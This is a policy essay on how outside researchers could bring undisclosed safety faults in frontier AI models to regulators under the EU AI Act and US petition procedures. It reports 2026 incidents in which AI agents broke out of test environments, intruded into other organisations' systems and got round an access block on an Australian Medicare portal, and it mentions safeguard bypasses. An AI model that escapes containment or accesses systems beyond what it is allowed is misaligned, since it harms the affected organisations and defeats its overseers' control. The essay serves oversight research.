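Articles 91 to 94 set out the powers that an alert can trigger. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

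Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk identified in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 94 gives developers procedural protections. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. More detailed rules on evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

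These powers could reveal an unpublished defect that no outsider could prove. Unlike the tablets that Valisure tested, a frontier model without its public safeguards is not on sale, and neither are the results of its developer's pre-release tests. The Commission can demand both. The panel can see some of this evidence too, but a request for documents needs the support of a third of its members, and only the panel's rapporteur for the task and two contributors may read the reply. The Commission or the panel's secretariat must also have appointed the rapporteur, so members who start work on an alert by themselves cannot choose a colleague to make the request.

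The main doubt is whether these powers cover models that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. On that view, the Office could act over the attack on Hugging Face but perhaps not over an equally dangerous model that stayed inside the laboratory. Anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggested avoiding the research exemption by treating such an escape as a failure of the company's risk assessment.

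### The first months of enforcement

The Commission appointed the 60 panel members on 1 June 2026. The rules reserve at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU and its close partners, and call for at least one expert from each country with a suitable applicant. Before the selection, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, worried in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas would crowd out specialists. Zenner wanted people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies.

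The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists among the panel's members Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research; Adam Gleave, who co-founded the research group FAR.AI; and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A researcher with a technical finding could therefore easily identify members who would understand it.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one on safety, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, on copyright and training data. It dates the requests to 29 August and calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information".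 That wording leaves some doubt about how far recipients had to answer, although dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also described the requests to several Chinese companies as binding.

The Commission learned of the summer's most serious incidents before the public did. OpenAI and Anthropic told it privately that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to officials quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Office had just asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

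The panel helped write questions for the companies after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, and what the companies had since changed. The panel did this without any announced vote or alert, so its informal advice has so far mattered more than its power to issue alerts.

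No qualified alert or downstream complaint appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Office handles complaints confidentially, so the lack of a public one is weak evidence that nobody has filed one. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

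### How an outsider's finding could reach the AI Office

Suppose an independent researcher discovers, before anyone else, that a model already on sale will help plan an attack on a power grid if she splits the request into harmless-looking steps. She could first report it to the developer, which can fix the fault fastest.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to make it easier for users and other third parties to report serious incidents, either to the company or directly to the authorities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not signed it.

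Signatories to the Code also commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, and to not retaliating against them for responsible testing and publication. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding. The delay gives the developer time to repair a fault before criminals read about it, while the limit prevents it from suppressing the research.

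The finding could still go no further than the company. The Act's definition of a serious incident generally requires actual harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and no attack has occurred in this example. Signatories must also update the safety report they give the AI Office if they have reason to think a model's risks are no longer acceptable. But the developer makes that judgement first, and it may decide that a new filter has solved the problem.

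The whistleblower tool would probably not help the researcher herself. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) lists engineers, contractors and compliance staff among those who can use it. An evaluator hired by the developer might qualify, but an academic who used only the public version probably would not. An employee who handled her report could use the tool if the company ignored the report. Since 2 August, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

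She could instead persuade a company that builds on the model to file a complaint under Article 89(2). The company would have to argue that the developer had breached a duty, for example by assessing the risk badly, and a single dangerous answer does not prove that. An alert on the first ground avoids this difficulty, because the panel only has to suspect a risk, not a breach.

A panel member therefore looks like her best contact. The member could repeat the test and propose an alert, but does not have to reply to her or act. Under the regulation, members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an alert they start themselves is unpaid. They would then have to persuade enough colleagues, many of whom work on other subjects, to reach 31 votes. The panel can also hold hearings to gather evidence if at least three members ask and the chair agrees. But it must publish the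 participants and conclusions, so a hearing is a poor place to discuss a fault that others could exploit.

Even after a successful vote, the Office could close the alert without giving reasons. The researcher might never find out, because the member who helped her could not pass on confidential information.

### Challenging a refusal to act

EU courts would probably not force the Commission to investigate. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a person can sue an EU institution for failing to act, but only over an act that the institution should have addressed to her or that directly concerns her. She must first call on the institution to act and give it two months to respond. If it refuses within that time, she normally has to challenge the refusal under Article 263 and show that it changed her legal position.

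Two older cases suggest how judges might treat such a claim. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a Belgian banana trader wanted the Commission to take France to court over its import rules. The Court of Justice held that the trader could not challenge the Commission's inaction, because the Commission had discretion over whether to sue. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), an Italian car dealer had complained that BMW was breaking competition law. The court let the Commission prioritize other cases, but required it to examine the complaint carefully and give reasons for closing it, which judges could review.

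The researcher's position is closer to that of the banana trader, since the Act gives her no right to complain about a model's safety and provides only that the Commission "may" respond to an alert. A downstream company has a better case because Article 89(2) expressly allows it to complain, as competition law allowed the car dealer to do. But unlike the competition rules, the AI Act does not set out how the Commission must reject a complaint. The panel is an advisory body within the Commission's structure and probably could not sue over a closed alert. No EU court appears to have ruled on these questions.

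The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, is a more realistic option. Any EU citizen or resident can complain to the Ombudsman without a lawyer and without showing that they were personally harmed. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also entitles anyone who writes to an EU institution in an official language to an answer in that language. The researcher could write to the AI Office about the model outside the formal channels, and complain to the Ombudsman if the office ignored her or took too long to reply.

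The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's file, including documents the researcher could not see, and can criticise a missing or inadequate explanation. PPC Land notes that the Office's privacy statement for downstream complaints already lists the Ombudsman as a possible recipient of files. But the Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to evaluate a model, and is unlikely to overrule its technical judgement of a risk.

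## Could these channels reach an undisclosed defect in a frontier model?

Suppose an independent evaluator tests a chatbot that a company released six weeks ago. The company's policy forbids the chatbot from helping anyone make poison gas, but it gives such help in 30 of the 100 ordinary conversations she has with it. No one has been harmed. She reports the problem to the company, which thanks her but publishes nothing, so she asks a public authority to investigate and tell her what it decides.

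NHTSA, the NRC, the FDA and the EPA do not regulate general-purpose chatbots, so the table applies their procedures as if an AI regulator had copied them. It applies California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act directly. It leaves out the CPSC, which does not accept petitions about a single product.

| Channel | Would her filing qualify? | Who must answer? | By when? | What becomes public? | Can a court review the answer? |
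|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | By analogy, yes | NHTSA | 120 days, often missed | The reasons for a denial | No |
| Nuclear | By analogy, yes, if staff have not already reviewed the issue | The NRC | About nine months, as a goal | Her name, the petition and the decision | Very rarely |
| Drugs | By analogy, doubtful, since the FDA often refuses requests to investigate | The FDA | 180 days, but a tentative reply is enough | The petition, apart from confidential passages, and the decision | Rarely, unless she asks for a rule |
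| Chemicals | By analogy, yes, if she asks for a rule or a testing order | The EPA | 90 days | The reasons for a denial | Yes, and afresh if she asks for a new rule or order |
| SB 53 | She can send a report, but the fault is not a critical safety incident | Nobody | No deadline | Nothing about her report | There is no answer to review |
| AI Act | Only through a company that builds on the model, or the scientific panel | The AI Office, which owes her nothing directly | Two weeks for a panel alert, no deadline for a complaint | Nothing required | Probably not |

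The car procedure fits her request most closely, because NHTSA can treat poor performance as a defect before anyone gets hurt. The chemical procedure is stronger if, instead of demanding a repair, she asks the regulator to make the company test its safeguard. In court, she would then have to prove that the regulator had too little information and that many people were using the chatbot, but not that the chatbot was dangerous.

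The two AI laws offer her less. In California, her best argument would be that the company broke a promise in its safety framework, as the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had done, but the Attorney General would not have to reply. In Europe, she would need to persuade someone else to act for her.

### When only the developer can see the fault

Suppose the company's staff found the failure in a model they use internally and have not released. An outsider would have nothing to put in most petitions. Even a request for testing, like those the chemical procedure allows, would probably fail, because she would struggle to show that many people are exposed to an unreleased model.

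An employee has the facts, but NHTSA and the NRC would not let her petition anonymously. SB 53's protection for safety staff and the EU's anonymous whistleblower tool would serve her better. The EU's Code of Practice also covers whistleblower protection, and its signatories have been expected to comply since August 2025, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models.

These protections depend on an employee noticing the problem. In 2026 some models broke into other organisations' computers without anyone at the developer noticing for weeks or months.

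### Two incidents that outsiders could not have reported

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The models were meant to attack fictional targets without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

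The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A member of the public could not have found the problem by testing Claude either, because the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

The other incident took place on 18 June. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and got round a block on some of the information. OpenAI told the magazine of the Australian Computer Society that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Ministers called the impact relatively minor.

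OpenAI found the access during a review begun after the July incidents. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), official documents show that the company had an internal record of it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, and officials saw the email about 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the breach. The prime minister announced it on 24 September, 98 days after it happened.

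Before those announcements, an outsider had nothing to cite in a petition. Even the owners of the computers did not know what had happened, so a right to petition would have been useful only after the companies disclosed it.

A duty on developers to report incidents could fill this gap, but only if it covers incidents that cause little harm. Going by the companies' accounts, neither case clearly fits SB 53's list of reportable incidents, most of which require death, injury or a catastrophe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counted four jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. Australia, which plans AI safety legislation for 2027, was not among them.

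Wei and Heim also reviewed reporting systems in nine hazardous industries and found that mandatory reporting generally covers serious harm, although near misses are much more common. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. The exact wording of a law also affects what companies report. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach reporting laws, companies did not report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

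*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses and dangerous capabilities to the government, other participating developers and independent experts. Only the government would receive commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models. This could help petitioners, because some outside experts would learn of faults they cannot observe themselves. Confidentiality rules might still prevent them from citing what they had read.

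Whistleblower protection could have shortened the delay in Australia, because someone at OpenAI knew about the access for at least 29 days before the company told the government. It could not have helped with the Anthropic incidents before July, because apparently nobody at the company knew about them before then.

An inspector with access to the logs could have found both. Anthropic needed only a day to identify its three incidents, so such a search is practical once someone has a reason to do it. The European Commission can demand such records, and California's subpoena to OpenAI shows how much such a demand can reveal. The federal FRONTIER bill would give part of this work to private auditors. Sexton (2026) explains in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that an auditor would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The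 Secretary could suspend models, including those still in development. The AI companies would pay the auditors, who might therefore be slow to deliver bad news.

### Proving a fault that does not appear every time

The evaluator with the chatbot has evidence, but a regulator may find it hard to check. If the chatbot fails in 30 percent of conversations, independently of one another, an official who tries it once has a 70 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. After ten tries, that chance falls to about 3 percent. If the failure rate were only 1 percent, the official would still have a 37 percent chance of missing the fault after 100 tries, even though a product with millions of users would fail often at that rate.

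The evaluator's figure is also uncertain. With 30 failures in 100 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 21 to 40 percent. Her petition should therefore report every trial, including those in which the safeguard worked. The FDA's certification rule would be a good model, because it made the weakness of Valisure's ranitidine result visible.

The petitioner must also identify exactly what she tested. The FDA could buy the same tablets as Valisure, but a company can change a hosted model overnight without telling its users. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often cannot see which version they are using, and that a fault may be impossible to reproduce after the company repairs it. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the version, how the user accessed the model and where she was, but most reporting forms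 collect only the model's name. A regulator could partly solve this by requiring developers to keep old versions and logs while a petition is open.

Terms of use are another obstacle, because they may forbid some kinds of safety testing and a company can close the account of anyone who breaks them. Signatories to the EU's code promise not to retaliate against evaluators for responsible testing, but a researcher elsewhere may have no such promise. Wei and Heim report that people commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting incidents. Legal protection for good-faith testing would therefore probably bring in more evidence than a better form would.

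At the DEF CON 32 security conference, organisers gave participants a description of what a model was meant to do and asked for statistically valid reports of failures. An independent panel decided disputed cases. A regulator could use a similar panel in its technical review, so that neither the evaluator nor the developer has the final say on whether a test was fair.

### When the model retires before the answer arrives

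OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT 174 days after releasing it. Suppose the evaluator had found the defect in that model and filed a petition 42 days after the release.

| Decision deadline | Answer due, counted from the release | Time left in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, as for the EPA | Day 132 | 42 days |
| 120 days, as for NHTSA | Day 162 | 12 days |
| 180 days, as for the FDA | Day 222 | None, since the model left 48 days earlier |

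Even granting a petition would only begin an investigation or a rulemaking. A late car recall still protects people, because cars stay on the road long after production ends. But a late answer about a retired chatbot might protect nobody, and the regulator could dismiss the petition as pointless.

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. A company can remove a model from its chatbot and still supply it to business customers, and the next model may have the same weakness. A company also can't recall an open-weight model, because people may already have downloaded its files. The evaluator should therefore ask the regulator to examine the safeguard in the named model and in any successor that uses it.

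A shorter deadline would help more. The two weeks the AI Office has for a panel alert would be enough to decide whether her evidence justified a closer look, if the office had staff ready to repeat the test, but not to establish why the safeguard failed. A procedure could set a two-week deadline for the first decision and a later one for the findings, and require published reasons for both.

### Keeping the details out of an open file

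A public petition about the chatbot could teach other people how to get dangerous help. Some attacks work on models from several companies, so publishing the details could expose users of other models even after one company has fixed its own.

In a sealed filing, the evaluator would give the regulator two documents. One would name the model and describe the failure in general terms, and the regulator would publish it immediately. The other would contain the conversations and the test method, and only the regulator, the developer and any other affected companies would see it. The FDA already accepts a redacted copy alongside a full one, although it did not design that procedure for faults that others could exploit.

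The main danger is that a sealed file is never made public. The CPSC's restrictions kept the Rock 'n Play's name out of a warning about infant deaths, and companies have an interest in similar secrecy. The regulator should therefore set a publication date when it receives the filing and publicly explain any extension. The EU's code normally limits a developer's delay to 30 business days, which is a sensible starting point. If a fault has no known fix, the regulator could publish the failure rate and the developer's response but withhold the method for longer.

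The regulator would also need to keep the file secure. Kolt and colleagues list information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs, along with technical skill, the power to act and independence. An accidental release like the CPSC's could do far more damage if the file explained how to get dangerous help from a chatbot.

### One report for every affected company

Computer security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which they give affected companies time to repair a fault before publishing it. Longpre and colleagues wanted to make this easier for AI. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts between June and August 2025. The experts came from 32 organisations, including AI companies, security groups, universities and incident databases. Some security researchers also tried early versions of a new form by reporting faults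 they had already found.

Only three of the 12 existing systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. The number of questions ranged from 7 to 53. Many AI researchers did not know which systems existed, and there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same fault. Few systems included guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

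Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to address these problems. Following an earlier paper by Longpre and colleagues (2025), it accepts a broad range of flaws, including those that have not yet caused harm. The form first asks whether harm has occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the sender to specialist authorities. Otherwise, the form asks up to 30 questions in total, six of them required, and produces a report that the sender can download or send to several organisations at once. The system does not keep a central copy.

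The evaluator could use FLARE-AI to tell the chatbot's developer and its competitors about her finding in one step, but it is less clear that they would repair the fault. The trials improved the form, but Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. They also describe it as a coordination tool that does not prepare filings for particular regulators. The recipients do not owe her a reasoned answer, so a FLARE-AI report can complement a petition but not replace one. A regulator could still accept the same report as the technical part of a petition, so she would not have to write everything twice.

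### Deciding which reports to examine first

A regulator that accepts reports from everyone may receive far more than it can check. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) used a computer simulation to compare four ways of choosing which reports to check. The simulated regulator received on average 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts, and could handle about half of the work.

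Each report had a cost, a damage score and an accessibility score from 0 to 1, which measured how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The priority score was the natural logarithm of 1 plus accessibility times damage. A fault with accessibility 0.9 and damage 100 scores 4.5, and one with accessibility 0.2 and damage 500 scores 4.6. The formula ranks a moderate problem that many people can encounter almost level with a much worse one that few can.

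Cebrian and colleagues ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months, using the first three to set the regulator's capacity.

| Policy | Average damage score of reports handled | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 |
| Random choice | 205 | 8.2 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 |
| High priority, with a spread of risk types | 458 | 9.7 |

Handling the highest-priority reports first roughly tripled the average damage score compared with handling reports in the order they arrived, but the regulator handled a smaller share of ordinary users' reports. When the researchers let this affect people's willingness to report, experts became more willing and ordinary users less so. Problems that users tend to notice, such as failures of content moderation, then became more common again.

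The size of the advantage depends on the researchers' decision to give expert reports much higher damage scores from the start. They also tried the method on 152,296 toxic conversations with ChatGPT, but derived both cost and damage from automated toxicity scores. That test shows that the method can sort a large dataset, but not that it finds the most dangerous faults. The result about ordinary users is still a useful warning, because their complaints may be the first sign that a safeguard fails under normal use.

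A regulator that accepts petitions also cannot ignore low-priority filings, because it owes each petitioner an answer. It could give every valid petition a short reasoned reply and keep the full technical review for the most serious ones. It could group petitions about the same failure, count them as evidence of how common the failure is, and answer them in one decision.

### Objections to an AI enforcement petition

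It is unclear whether anyone has published a detailed proposal for an enforcement petition about frontier AI. Fight for the Future's *Tell Lawmakers* asks people to sign a petition for a congressional hearing after the Hugging Face attack, but Congress does not have to respond. The blueprint by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, would require each developer's safety framework to meet minimum federal standards, which mainly places a duty on companies. An enforcement petition would instead give outsiders a right to a decision from the regulator, and people could reasonably object to giving them that right.

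Petitions could flood the regulator. Neither the EPA's chemical procedure nor the NRC's has attracted many, but far more people use chatbots than live near reactors, and they can use AI to write a plausible petition in minutes. Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints could overwhelm a system meant for safety problems. Requiring a named model, repeated trials and a record of the results would exclude many weak filings. It would also exclude some users who have noticed a real fault but cannot test it properly, so those users would still need a simple way to complain.

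Competitors could also use petitions to damage each other. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the order to talks between Amazon's chief executive and officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently.

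This is the closest real case to the evaluator's chatbot, and it shows that companies can already use private warnings against each other. A petition procedure could make this harder. The regulator could require petitioners to declare their commercial interests and disclose results that count against them. It could then run the same test on competing models, and it would have to publish reasons for its decision. A competitor's report may still be correct, so the regulator should check the evidence before considering the motive.

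The shortage of expert staff is harder to solve. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would be a natural place to repeat these tests in the United States, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year to vet frontier models. Handling petitions alone would cost much less. If each took 150 hours, roughly what some NRC staff spent on one petition, 100 petitions a year would occupy about eight full-time people. The regulator would still have to compete with AI companies for people who can judge a test of a dangerous capability. It could borrow specialists from universities for individual reviews, provided they declared any links to the developer or its rivals.
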